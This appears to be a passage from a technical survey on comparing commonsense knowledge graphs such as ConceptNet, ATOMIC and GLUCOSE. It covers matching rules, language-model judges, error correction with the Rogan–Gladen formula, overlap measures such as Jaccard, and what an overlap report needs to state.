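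The eight pairs below are constructed examples, not entries from the resources. Each pair uses relations that an alignment might treat as equivalent.

| Pair | First entry | Second entry | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | (drink coffee, Causes, stay awake) | (drink coffee, Causes, stay awake) | Yes |
| Breakfast | (PersonX eats breakfast, xEffect, gains energy) | (eat breakfast, Causes, gain energy) | Yes |
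| Dishes | (PersonX washes the dirty dishes, xNeed, to fill the sink) | (wash dishes, HasPrerequisite, fill the sink) | Yes |
| Car | (PersonX buys a car, xNeed, to save money) | (purchase a car, HasPrerequisite, put money aside) | Yes |
| Puppy | (PersonX adopts a puppy, xNeed, to visit a shelter) | (adopt a pet, HasPrerequisite, visit a shelter) | The second is more general |
| Bed | (PersonX goes to bed, xEffect, does not sleep) | (go to bed, Causes, sleep) | No |
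| Forgiveness | (PersonX forgives PersonY, xReact, feels relieved) | (PersonY forgives PersonX, xReact, feels relieved) | No |
| Painting | (PersonX paints a room, xNeed, to buy a roller) | (paint a portrait, HasPrerequisite, buy a canvas) | No |

The next table shows which pairs each of four rules accepts, with the strictest rule on the left. The last column gives only expected results, because actual results depend on the model and the threshold.

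| Pair | Exact strings | Normalised strings | Main verbs, then shared words | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breakfast | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dishes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Car | No | No | No | Probably |
| Puppy | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Bed | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Forgiveness | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Painting | No | No | No | Probably not |

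### Exact and normalised strings

Exact matching accepts only the coffee pair. Its matches are usually right, even though many words are ambiguous, because the tail tends to show which sense is meant. For example, ConceptNet contains both (mouse, PartOf, computer) and (mouse, PartOf, rodent family), and the tails make clear that the first mouse is a device and the second an animal. But exact matching is useless for comparing ATOMIC with ConceptNet, because ATOMIC's events begin with "PersonX" and ConceptNet's do not, so almost nothing could match.

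Hwang and colleagues therefore normalised the heads and tails before comparing them:

1. They put the text in lowercase and removed extra spaces, punctuation and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "to".
2. They removed exact duplicates within each resource.
3. They reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, so that "eats" became "eat".
4. In ATOMIC and ATOMIC 2020, they deleted PersonX, PersonY or PersonZ at the start of a phrase and replaced it with "person" elsewhere.

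These steps turn both heads of the breakfast pair into "eat breakfast". They don't make the dishes pair match, because one extra adjective makes "wash dirty dish" a different string from "wash dish".

Normalisation can also create false matches. "PersonX forgives PersonY" and "PersonY forgives PersonX" both become "forgive person", although in one case the forgiver feels relieved and in the other the forgiven person does. The bed pair matches if the stopword list includes "not", as several widely used lists do. Such errors are probably rare, since both the head and the tail must end up identical, but they are most likely in comparisons of social knowledge.

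The order of the steps also matters slightly. Hwang and colleagues removed duplicates before reducing words to their dictionary forms, so two entries that differ only in "eat" and "eats" both stay in the resource, and both can match the same entry in another resource.

### GLUCOSE's search by main verb

Mostafazadeh and colleagues used a looser test to measure how much of GLUCOSE was new. They reduced each general rule in GLUCOSE to the main verb on each side of the connective. They then searched ConceptNet and ATOMIC for triples with an equivalent relation and those two verbs, using fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling. From the many hits, they kept the triples that shared more than 50% of their words with the GLUCOSE rule.

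The painting pair shows why the search needs the second step. Both entries contain the verbs "paint" and "buy", so the search finds a match. But only two of the first entry's four content words (paint, room, buy, roller) occur in the second. That is exactly 50%, so the filter rejects the pair. The dishes pair passes with four words out of five, and the puppy pair with three out of four. These counts use the first entry's content words as the total, though Mostafazadeh and colleagues do not specify how they counted.

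The table shows which relations they searched and what share of GLUCOSE's general rules they found a match for. They also searched ConceptNet's Causes relation for every dimension.

| GLUCOSE dimension | ConceptNet relations besides Causes | ATOMIC relations | Found in ConceptNet | Found in ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Causing or enabling event | HasSubevent, HasFirstSubevent, HasLastSubevent, HasPrerequisite | xEffect, oEffect | 1.2% | 7.8% |
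| 2. Motivating emotion or drive | Desires, CausesDesire, MotivatedByGoal | xAttr, xIntent | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 5. Other enabling attribute | Desires, CausesDesire | xAttr, xWant, oWant | 0% | 2.9% |
| 6. Resulting event | as for dimension 1 | xEffect, oEffect | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| 7. Resulting emotion | as for dimension 2 | xReact, oReact | 0% | 1.8% |
| 10. Other resulting change | Desires, CausesDesire | xAttr, xWant, oWant | 0% | 4.9% |
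| 3, 4, 8, 9. Locations and possessions | none | none | 0% | 0% |

The team repeated the ConceptNet search with GLUCOSE's specific statements and got nearly identical results. In the slides *Causal Knowledge Graphs for Natural Language Understanding*, team member Kalyanpur gives the same percentages but a smaller total of 620,000 rules, so the team may have measured the overlap before it finished collecting rules.

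The percentages give the share of GLUCOSE that the other resources contain. The share of ATOMIC that GLUCOSE contains could be quite different. Mostafazadeh and colleagues argue that GLUCOSE's dimensions cover every kind of knowledge in ATOMIC, but acknowledge that ATOMIC must hold individual facts that GLUCOSE lacks, because some ATOMIC events never occur in GLUCOSE's stories.

They call their figures a ceiling on the overlap because the search was lenient about most words, but it was strict about verbs. GLUCOSE has a rule that someone who makes food then eats it, and ATOMIC has the triple (PersonX bakes bread, xEffect, eat food). The triple contains "eat" and "food", two of the rule's three content words, so the pair would pass the 50% filter. But a search for "make" should not return a triple with "bake". If fuzzy matching did return it, the reason would be that the two words differ by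 one letter, not that baking is a way of making food.

People often choose different verbs for the same event. In one GLUCOSE story, Karen makes a pan of lasagna. A worker's general rule for this sentence has someone "prepare" a dish, while models trained on GLUCOSE wrote "makes" and "cooks". Each verb would lead to a different search.

Other features of the method also reduce the number of matches:

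- **Missing relations.** The team didn't search ATOMIC's xNeed relation for any dimension, although it holds the kind of enabling event that dimension 1 collects. ATOMIC 2020 has 128,955 xNeed triples, most of them from ATOMIC.
- **Fixed verbs.** Workers could only use the verb "possess" for possessions. ConceptNet's volunteers would more naturally write "have a bike", which a search for "possess" cannot find.
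- **Long rules.** A general rule can include descriptions such as "that is Someone A's vehicle". A short triple may express the main point and still share less than half the words.

ATOMIC's zeros for locations and possessions also come from the mapping, which lists no ATOMIC relations to search for these dimensions. The figures are therefore an upper limit only on what this search could find. The true overlap could be higher, and the percentages alone do not show by how much.

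### Similarity of sentence embeddings

A sentence-embedding model turns a phrase into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers, in such a way that phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity. For vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The program accepts a pair if its similarity exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add matches, so any coverage figure, including ConceptNet's recall of what people say, depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

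Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents*, used embeddings to group paraphrases while building ASCENT++. "Elephant eats grass", "elephant feeds on grass" and "elephant consumes grass" have different verbs, so a search by main verb would not match them. The team joined the three parts of each triple into one string, computed its vector, and grouped triples with nearby vectors. They measured closeness by distance instead of cosine, but the two are equivalent for vectors of length 1 because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine.

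A threshold is needed because every entry has a nearest neighbour, even when the other resource contains nothing like it. Romero and Razniewski therefore tried keeping only the closest 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 nearest-neighbour pairs.

Embeddings are poor at showing who did what to whom. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Context?*, compared two pairs of sentences. The sentences in the first pair differed only in word order, and those in the second swapped the subject and object, so that the winner became the loser. Seven standard measures, including two embedding models, gave both pairs almost the same high score. The forgiveness pair has the same structure as the second pair, so an embedding model would probably score it as a match.

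Arumugam and colleagues propose a measure that also compares the structure of the triples in each text. It scored the first pair at 1.00 and the swapped pair at 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5. But it needs texts long enough to contain several triples. On short texts, which averaged 10 to 22 words but were still longer than a single ConceptNet entry, its F1 (a combined score for missed and false matches) was 6 to 7 points lower than the better embedding model's.

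A simpler precaution is to compare heads with heads and tails with tails, as Arumugam and colleagues do when they sort errors into types. This distinguishes "A causes B" from "B causes A", but it doesn't catch the swap in the forgiveness example, which happens inside the head.

A comparison can also miss entries that mean the same thing. *RFCLLM* (2026), which tests language models on the rules of network protocols, rejects cosine similarity because it often fails to match two technical terms for the same thing. Everyday vocabulary should cause fewer missed matches, but the similarity score for "put money aside" and "save money" could still fall below a strict threshold.

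### People and language models as judges

People can settle most of these cases by reading the entries, so researchers test every other matching rule against human judgement. But pairing each of GLUCOSE's 335,000 general rules with each of ATOMIC's 877,108 triples would give about 294 billion pairs, too many for people or even a language model to read. A practical comparison starts with a loose search that finds, for example, the ten nearest entries by cosine similarity. The judge, whether a person or a model, then reads only those. If the search misses an entry's counterpart, the entry will count as unmatched however good the judge is.

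The judge also needs a definition of a match. Nguyen and colleagues give three statements about buses: they are used for transporting people, they are used for bringing children to school, and they carry passengers. The first and last are equivalent, while the one about school is a special case. A judge who requires equivalence would therefore match only the first and last, but would find more matches if special cases also counted.

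For coverage, it is often enough that one entry follows from the other. If adopting a pet requires visiting a shelter, then so does adopting a puppy, so a resource with the general entry arguably covers the specific one. The entry about puppies does not cover the one about pets, because some pets, such as goldfish, usually come from shops. Commonsense statements have so many such exceptions that even inferring the specific entry from the general one is only a reasonable guess. The instructions should state which direction counts, or two careful judges may choose differently and report different percentages.

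Language models have become much better at such judgements. The thesis *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) includes a test in which ChatGPT and human annotators agreed on only 54% of yes-or-no decisions about paraphrases, roughly what guessing would achieve. Newer results for whole sentences are far higher:

- In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an automatic check of whether two questions ask the same thing agreed with people in 92.4% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the dataset. The figures concern paraphrases that the check had accepted, so they reveal little about good paraphrases that it rejected.
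- In *Brittlebench* (2026), a model judged whether rewording a question had changed its meaning and agreed with people 94.0% of the time.
- The judge in *RFCLLM* agreed with the researchers on 98% of 50 short answers. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 90%.

Agreement tends to be lower for triples. In *GRID* (2026), a paper on knowledge graphs built from computer security texts, reviewers checked 378 decisions by a model. They agreed with 80.6% of its decisions on whether an extracted triple was correct and 91.4% of those on whether the extracted graph contained a given triple. The reviewers saw the model's answer and recorded whether they agreed, which may have made them more lenient.

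Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, gave a model a task close to entry matching. The model read a list of triples about a person, place or thing and decided whether another triple followed from the list, contradicted it, or did neither. It agreed with people on 75% of 100 triples, and 84% of the time when it compared triples with passages of text instead. The team chose a fairly small model, Gemma 4 26B, partly for its low cost, and a stronger one might do better.

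They also tested this judge on triples with known answers. It accepted 91.5% of the triples taken from Wikipedia articles in its reference text. When they replaced the last part of each triple with one from an unrelated subject, it accepted only 2.2%. This shows that the judge doesn't accept everything, but the altered triples were easy to reject. A pair like the forgiveness one, which has the same words in different roles, is a harder test.

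A high agreement rate can also be misleading. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), a Gemini model and the majority of three annotators agreed on 97.7% of 1,000 decisions about whether a passage supported a triple. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.798. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 89% agreement, presumably because the passages supported most of the triples. Against individual annotators, the model's kappa was 0.640 to 0.700, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other.

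In entry matching, by contrast, most candidate pairs are usually not matches. If only 5% are real matches, a judge that rejects every pair will agree with people 95% of the time but find no matches. A single agreement figure is therefore not enough to correct an overlap percentage. None of these tests used ConceptNet, ATOMIC or GLUCOSE, so a comparison of those resources needs its own test of the judge.

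### Auditing a matching rule and correcting the result

An audit measures two error rates on a sample that people have labelled. The *hit rate* is the share of entries with a real counterpart for which the rule finds a match. The *false-match rate* is the share of entries without a counterpart for which the rule nevertheless finds one. The observed overlap combines correct and false matches:

observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-match rate

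Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − false-match rate) / (hit rate − false-match rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula in different notation and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use the formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

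Suppose, hypothetically, that a rule finds matches for 6% of a resource's entries, with a hit rate of 40% and a false-match rate of 2%. The corrected share is (6 − 2) / (40 − 2), or about 10.5%. For a resource of 10,000 entries, the numbers would be:

| | Rule finds a match | Rule finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart exists | 421 | 632 | 1,053 |
| No counterpart exists | 179 | 8,768 | 8,947 |
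| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The rule misses more than half of the real counterparts, and 30% of the matches it reports are false. The two errors partly cancel out, which is why the observed 6% isn't further from the true figure.

The error rates must be calculated per entry rather than per pair of entries, because each GLUCOSE rule has 877,108 possible partners in ATOMIC. If a matcher wrongly accepted one pair in a million, and its errors were independent, about 58% of the rules would receive at least one false match. People labeling an entry therefore have to search the other resource thoroughly, trying synonyms and related events, before concluding that it has no counterpart. They cannot find missed matches by checking only the matcher's results.

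#### When an observed figure is a ceiling

The formula also lets us test the claim that GLUCOSE's figures are a ceiling. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones. The switch happens where the true share equals the false-match rate divided by the sum of the false-match rate and the miss rate (1 minus the hit rate). For the hypothetical rule this is 2 / (2 + 60), or 3.2%, so the observed figure is too high only if the true overlap is below 3.2%.

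Calculating an upper limit on the true overlap requires the search's hit rate, meaning the share of real matches it finds. False matches can only inflate the observed overlap, so the true overlap can't exceed the observed figure divided by the hit rate. Mostafazadeh and colleagues did not measure the hit rate, so the rates used here are only illustrations. GLUCOSE's highest reported overlap is with ATOMIC, where 7.8% of its dimension 1 rules were found. A hit rate of 40% would put the upper limit at 19.5%, and a hit rate of 20% would put it at 39%. For ConceptNet's 1.2%, a hit rate of 20% would give an upper limit of 6%. Even at 39%, most of GLUCOSE's dimension 1 rules would have no counterpart in ATOMIC, but the overlap would be five times the reported figure.

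#### Drawing the sample

A random sample is inefficient. In the hypothetical resource, 200 random entries would include only about 21 with a counterpart, too few to estimate the hit rate. Sampling the matched and unmatched entries separately works better. If people check 100 of the 600 matched entries and find 70 correct, then check 300 of the 9,400 unmatched ones and find counterparts for 20, the results scale up to 420 plus about 627 entries with counterparts, again about 10.5% of the resource. This method estimates the true share directly. The correction formula is useful for applying the error rates to entries outside the audited set.

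The unmatched group needs the larger sample because it's much bigger. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, audited a model that judged whether two answers were equivalent. People checked 135 of the 2,887 answers it had accepted without an exact match and 135 of the 311,324 it had rejected. They estimated that over 95% of the acceptances were right, and they found no mistakes among the rejections. But with a sample of only 135, the error rate among the rejections could still be as high as about 2.2%. That would be some 6,800 missed answers, more than twice the number accepted without an exact match.

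The correction treats people's labels as the truth, but people make mistakes too. Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues (*Selective Reception*, 2026) asked two experts to check a model's judgements about medieval Jewish commentaries. The experts agreed with each other only weakly, so the team used the resulting scores only for relative comparisons. Everyday statements should be easier to judge, but people without instructions about special cases would still disagree about the puppy pair. Two people should label the same entries independently before anyone relies on a corrected figure.

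#### Uncertainty and reuse

Small errors in the audit have large effects when overlap is low. In the hypothetical case, a false-match rate of 1% instead of 2% would raise the corrected share from 10.5% to 12.8%, and a rate of 3% would lower it to 8.1%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, from which one can calculate a margin of error:

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × h(1 − h)/m₁] / (h − f)²

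Here o is the observed share, t the corrected share, h the hit rate and f the false-match rate. The matcher processed n entries, and people labelled m₁ entries that have a counterpart and m₀ that don't. For the hypothetical resource, with 100 labelled entries of each kind, the 95% margin is about 7 percentage points either way, so the true share could be from about 3% to 18%. Labelling 1,000 entries that have no counterpart, instead of 100, would halve the margin. These figures are rough, and Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted version for small samples.

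The denominator is the hit rate minus the false-match rate. A rule that finds few real matches has a small denominator, which magnifies errors. Here the difference is 0.38, so an error of one point in the observed share becomes an error of 2.6 points in the corrected share. If the difference is close to zero, the rule can hardly distinguish entries that have counterparts from entries that don't, and it's better to change the rule than to correct its output.

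A correction estimated from one audit of a matching rule may not hold everywhere the rule is applied. In a study by Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a model judged biology answers from two other models. The difference between its hit rate and false-match rate was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler also shows that using the same correction for two models can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better.

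The same could happen when comparing how much of GLUCOSE appears in ATOMIC and ConceptNet. ATOMIC describes events with a person and a verb, as GLUCOSE does, while many ConceptNet nodes are single nouns. A search by main verb may therefore find a larger share of the true matches in ATOMIC, which would account for part of the gap between ATOMIC's 7.8% and ConceptNet's 1.2%. Measuring that part would require auditing the search separately for each resource, and preferably for each dimension.

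## Calculating overlap: ConceptNet and ATOMIC as a worked example

After aligning the relations and choosing a matching rule, a researcher can count the entries that two resources share. The choice of denominator can then change the overlap percentage severalfold. For ConceptNet and ATOMIC, Sap and colleagues reported overlaps of up to 7%, whereas Hwang and colleagues reported 0.1% in one direction and 0.3% in the other.

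### Three measures of overlap

Suppose that resource A has |A| entries, resource B has |B| entries, and they share S entries. Three measures are in common use:

share of A found in B = S / |A|

share of B found in A = S / |B|

Jaccard score = S / (|A| + |B| − S)

The Jaccard score subtracts S in the denominator because adding the two sizes counts every shared entry twice.

If A has 1,000 entries, B has 200, and they share 50, then B contains 5% of A, A contains 25% of B, and the Jaccard score is 50 / 1,150, or 4.3%. All three percentages are based on the same 50 entries, and the first two differ by a factor of five because A is five times as large as B.

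A difference in size also limits the Jaccard score. Even if A contained every entry in B, the score would be only 200 / 1,000, or 20%. The maximum is the size of the smaller resource divided by the size of the larger one. For ATOMIC (877,072 triples) and the commonsense subset of ConceptNet (300,000), it is 34%. A low score can mean that one resource is much bigger than the other, which partly explains why ConceptNet and WordNet score only 2.14%. The share of the larger resource found in the smaller one has the same limit, but the share of the smaller resource found in the larger one can reach 100%.

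Readers can work out the Jaccard score from the two shares even if a paper doesn't give the number of shared entries. With the shares written as fractions a and b:

Jaccard score = 1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1)

In the example, a is 0.05 and b is 0.25, so the score is 1 / (20 + 4 − 1), which is again 4.3%.

These formulas assume that each entry matches at most one entry in the other resource, but several entries can match the same one. Suppose A contains both (PersonX eats eggs, xNeed, to cook the egg) and (PersonX eats an egg, xNeed, to cook eggs), while B contains only the first. Normalisation reduces all of these entries to (eat egg, xNeed, cook egg), so both of A's entries match B's single entry. S could then be 2, counting matched entries in A, or 1, counting them in B. If S is 2, dividing it by B's one entry gives 200%.

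### The comparison in ATOMIC 2020

Hwang and colleagues describe their comparison of four resources as the first large-scale pairwise study. They searched each resource (the target) for the triples of every other resource (the source) and reported two percentages per search. *Coverage precision* is the share of the source found in the target. *Coverage recall* is meant to show how much of the target the source contains. Coverage precision does not measure whether triples are true. ATOMIC's coverage precision against ConceptNet is 0.1%, although crowdworkers accepted 88.5% of its triples as true.

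The table gives all the results, with ConceptNet standing for the commonsense subset.

| Source | Target | Coverage precision (%) | Coverage recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | ConceptNet | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| ConceptNet | ATOMIC | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ATOMIC | TransOMCS | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TransOMCS | ATOMIC | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOMIC | ATOMIC 2020 | 100.0 | 60.1 |
| ATOMIC 2020 | ATOMIC | 60.2 | 100.1 |
| ConceptNet | ATOMIC 2020 | 45.6 | 8.9 |
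| ATOMIC 2020 | ConceptNet | 9.3 | 47.8 |
| ConceptNet | TransOMCS | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| TransOMCS | ConceptNet | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| TransOMCS | ATOMIC 2020 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| ATOMIC 2020 | TransOMCS | 1.4 | 0.4 |

ATOMIC 2020's recall of ATOMIC is 100.1%. Hwang and colleagues explain that recall can exceed 100% because several triples in ATOMIC 2020 can match the same triple in ATOMIC.

The same effect is larger elsewhere in the table, though no impossible percentage makes it obvious there. The figures are consistent if both percentages in a row count the source's matched triples, with the first divided by the size of the source and the second by the size of the target. On that reading, about 16,500 ConceptNet triples have a match in TransOMCS (5.5% of 300,000), but about 22,800 TransOMCS triples have a match in ConceptNet (7.6% of 300,000), so some ConceptNet triples must match several in TransOMCS.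 The share of ConceptNet that TransOMCS contains is therefore 5.5%, the precision figure with ConceptNet as the source. The corresponding figure for ATOMIC 2020 is 45.6%, not 47.8%.

#### Recovering the number of shared triples

Hwang and colleagues don't say how many triples ATOMIC and ConceptNet share, but the sizes of the resources make it possible to estimate the number:

- 0.1% of ATOMIC's 877,072 triples is about 877.
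- 0.3% of ConceptNet's 300,000 triples is 900.

The two results agree, so the resources share roughly 900 triples. The Jaccard score is then 900 / (877,072 + 300,000 − 900), or 0.08%, against a possible maximum of 34%. Because of rounding, the reported 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, which gives between 750 and 1,050 shared triples and a score between 0.06% and 0.09%.

Removing duplicates must also have changed the sizes. The percentages imply that ATOMIC 2020 was 1.66 times as large as ATOMIC, but the published totals give a ratio of 1.52. Deduplication cannot make a resource larger, so ATOMIC presumably shrank to 800,000 triples or fewer and, by the same reasoning, ConceptNet to about 260,000 or fewer. With these sizes, the estimate of shared triples falls from 900 to about 800, and the Jaccard score hardly changes.

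#### TransOMCS

The same arithmetic suggests that the table's percentages for TransOMCS describe a filtered version of the resource. They imply that TransOMCS is about 18 times as large as the ConceptNet subset, but the full resource, with 18.48 million triples, is about 60 times as large. The lower ratio fits the 5.53 million triples that remained after Hwang and colleagues removed those with a confidence score below 0.5 for their experiments with language models. The accuracy figure of 41.7%, however, refers to the full resource.

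*TransOMCS* (2020) describes its resource as a noisier and much larger counterpart to the Open Mind Common Sense part of ConceptNet, in the same format. The two use the same relation names, so aligning relations should cause few problems. Yet even the filtered version of TransOMCS, which is 18 times the size of the ConceptNet subset, contains only 5.5% of that subset. Differences in wording and content must account for most of the missing 94.5%.

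The share of TransOMCS found in ConceptNet, 0.4%, is harder to interpret. ConceptNet is so much smaller than TransOMCS that the share could not exceed about 5.4%. Crowdworkers also rejected more than half of the triples in the full TransOMCS, so many of the unmatched triples are probably errors, and their absence from ConceptNet is not evidence that it lacks commonsense knowledge.

### The earlier comparison

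Sap and colleagues gave a separate overlap for each of their six groups of ATOMIC relations, but no total. We can estimate the total by weighting each group by its size. The sizes in the table come from ATOMIC 2020, whose social triples are mostly taken from ATOMIC. The last column assumes that the overlap percentages are shares of ATOMIC.

| Group | Reported overlap | Triples in the group | Implied matches |
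|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | 7% | 229,908 | 16,100 |
| Effects | 6% | 195,290 | 11,700 |
| Needs | 6% | 128,955 | 7,700 |
| Intents | 5% | 72,677 | 3,600 |
| Reactions | 2% | 148,633 | 3,000 |
| Attributes | 0% | 148,194 | 0 |
| All groups | 4.6% (estimated) | 923,657 | about 42,000 |

An overall figure of 4.6% would be more than 40 times the 0.1% that Hwang and colleagues found for the same pair of resources.

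### Why the two results differ

The two papers describe their methods in very different detail.

| | Sap and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet data | Not stated | Commonsense subset |
| Relation mapping | Stated | Stated |
| Matching rule | Not stated | Identical strings after normalisation |
| Denominator | Not stated | Each resource in turn |
| Level of detail | Six groups, no total | Total only |

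We can't reproduce the earlier result exactly without the missing details, but the sizes of the resources help show which differences could matter most.

Li, Taheri and colleagues, in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion*, took their triples only from the Open Mind Common Sense part of ConceptNet. The full graph adds mainly taxonomic and lexical triples, which could match almost nothing in ATOMIC. Including them in the total would have lowered the earlier percentages, so the choice of data is unlikely to explain why those percentages were higher.

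Pooling the groups explains little, since it only reduces the highest figure from 7% to 4.6%. The denominator could matter much more. Sap and colleagues describe the overlap of ATOMIC's triples with ConceptNet, which suggests that they divided by the number of ATOMIC triples. But that would require about 42,000 matches, and ConceptNet has few triples that could match. Ilievski and colleagues count about 71,000 temporal triples and 20,000 about desires and goals in ConceptNet's English graph. These 91,000 include every relation in the earlier mapping except HasProperty, which produced an overlap of 0%.

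If each ConceptNet triple matched only one ATOMIC triple, 42,000 matches would require almost half of the 91,000 ConceptNet triples to be in ATOMIC. The number required is lower because the mapping lets one triple count in several groups. For example, a HasSubevent triple could match a want, an effect, an intent and a reaction. Even so, 42,000 matches are hard to reconcile with the later count of about 900.

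The results are much closer if the earlier percentages are shares of ConceptNet's relevant triples. About 900 shared triples would be 1% of the 91,000, compared with the earlier 2% to 7% for most groups. A looser mapping and matching rule could plausibly explain the small gap that remains.

Hwang and colleagues mapped ConceptNet's three subevent relations to HasSubEvent, which is in ATOMIC 2020 but not in the original ATOMIC. If they also used this mapping for the comparison, only four ConceptNet relations could match anything in the original: Causes, CausesDesire, HasPrerequisite and MotivatedByGoal. Sap and colleagues allowed subevents to match as well. Under their mapping, a ConceptNet triple with ordering food as a step in going to a restaurant could match an ATOMIC triple in which someone who goes to a restaurant wants to order food.

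The later comparison counted a match only when the entire head and the entire tail were identical after normalisation. A slightly looser rule could find many more matches. For a different purpose, Li and colleagues counted two triples as similar if they had the same relation, one identical node, and another node with the same main word. That rule would match "a full stomach" with "a very full stomach", which the stricter rule would miss unless its stopword list included "very". It is unknown how much the matching rule contributed to the earlier percentages.

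A new comparison could separate these effects, because ATOMIC and ConceptNet are both public. It would use the later normalisation with the earlier mapping and report each group's matches against both denominators. If the overlap rose to several percent, the mapping and the denominator would explain most of the difference. If it stayed near 0.1% under either denominator, a looser matching rule in the earlier study would be the most likely explanation.

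For now, the later result is the better one to cite, because readers can tell what it measures. Its strict rule misses paraphrases, so it probably understates how much knowledge the two resources share. But even in the group with the highest overlap in the earlier study, 93% of the triples had no match.

### Overlap that comes from copying

ATOMIC 2020 contains 45.6% of the ConceptNet subset, while the original ATOMIC contains only 0.3%. Most of the increase probably comes from the 172,000 triples that Hwang and colleagues imported from ConceptNet. The 45.6% is at most 137,000 triples, so the imported triples could account for every match. This is not certain, because the subset comes from an older version of ConceptNet and may not include everything the team imported.

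The figure therefore measures how much of ConceptNet a user of ATOMIC 2020 also gets. It provides very little evidence of how often two groups of people independently write down the same fact. The distinction also matters when estimating the total amount of commonsense from overlap, since such estimates usually assume that the collections are independent.

The builders deliberately left out some kinds of triples, such as taxonomic ones, so not all of the unmatched half is knowledge they failed to collect.

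Testing for independent agreement would require removing the imported triples first. The roughly 130,000 everyday uses of objects that crowdworkers wrote for ATOMIC 2020 would be especially suitable for this test, because ConceptNet's volunteers recorded the same kind of knowledge under UsedFor. Low overlap there could not be explained by one resource covering people and the other covering objects. The published table can't be used for this test because it combines all relations and includes the imported triples.

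### Shared nodes and shared triples

Two resources can share many nodes but few triples. For example, both might have a node for drinking coffee, but one might record that the drinker first needs to brew it and the other that coffee keeps people awake.

Sap and colleagues found 25% of ATOMIC's events in ConceptNet but only 0.42% in OpenCyc, the public part of Cyc. OpenCyc has 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of them taxonomic. Both percentages measure shared nodes, so comparing either with the 0.1% of shared triples would be misleading.

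It is also unclear what counts as an event in these figures. If the term means the 24,313 base events, ConceptNet contains about 6,100 of them and OpenCyc about 100. If it means all 309,515 nodes in ATOMIC, the numbers rise to about 77,000 and 1,300. The larger numbers seem less likely. To build the Commonsense Knowledge Graph, Ilievski and colleagues shortened labels such as "personX accepts personY's invitation" to "accepts invitation" and then linked nodes with identical labels, which produced 74,259 links among ATOMIC, ConceptNet and Roget's thesaurus. For ATOMIC and ConceptNet alone to share 77,000 nodes, Sap and colleagues would probably have needed a looser matching rule.

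The structure of the two resources helps explain why they share so few triples about the events they have in common. *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion with Structural and Semantic Context* (2019) reports the size of the training data that researchers commonly use from each. The ConceptNet data have 100,000 triples and 78,088 nodes, so the average node is the head of about 1.3 triples. ATOMIC has an average of 36 triples for each base event.

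If a typical shared event had 1.3 triples in ConceptNet, at most 1.3 of ATOMIC's 36 triples about it could have a one-to-one match. That is less than 4%, even if ATOMIC contained everything ConceptNet records about the event. Since only a quarter of the events are shared, the limit for ATOMIC as a whole would be about 1%. These figures are rough, and the real limit may be higher, because familiar events probably have more triples than the average node and the 300,000-triple subset probably has more per node than the smaller selection. Still, the calculation suggests that the share of ATOMIC found in ConceptNet would be low even if people agreed closely about the events that appear in both.

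Both resources also record only a tiny fraction of the possible connections between their nodes. In the training data, ConceptNet has 16 triples for every million ordered pairs of nodes, and ATOMIC has nine. Most possible pairs make no sense, but even a familiar event has many sensible causes and consequences. Two people who each write down a few of them can easily choose different ones without disagreeing.

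Counting nodes as well as triples therefore makes an unmatched triple easier to interpret. If the event is missing from the other resource, contributors either recorded nothing about it or described it in different words. If the event is present, the resources differ in the relation or in what people chose to say about the event.

### What a report of overlap must state

A reader needs the following information to interpret an overlap figure or compare it with another:

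- **Version and size.** The report should name the release or subset of each resource and give its size after removing duplicates. ATOMIC has 877,108 triples according to Sap and colleagues but 732,723 in the graph built by Ilievski and colleagues. Using the smaller number would raise every share of ATOMIC by a fifth.
- **Relation mapping.** This includes the number of triples in each resource whose relation has no counterpart.
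- **Matching rule.** The description should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the comparison, including the order of the steps and the stopword list. Ideally, it also gives the rule's hit rate and false-match rate.
- **Matched entries on each side.** Together with the sizes, these two counts allow readers to calculate both shares and see how often several entries match the same one.
- **Results by relation.** A total can hide large differences, while separate percentages without counts cannot be combined.
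- **Common origins.** The report should say whether one resource copied from the other or both drew on the same source, and preferably repeat the calculation without the copied entries.
- **What was compared.** Readers need to know whether a percentage refers to nodes or triples.

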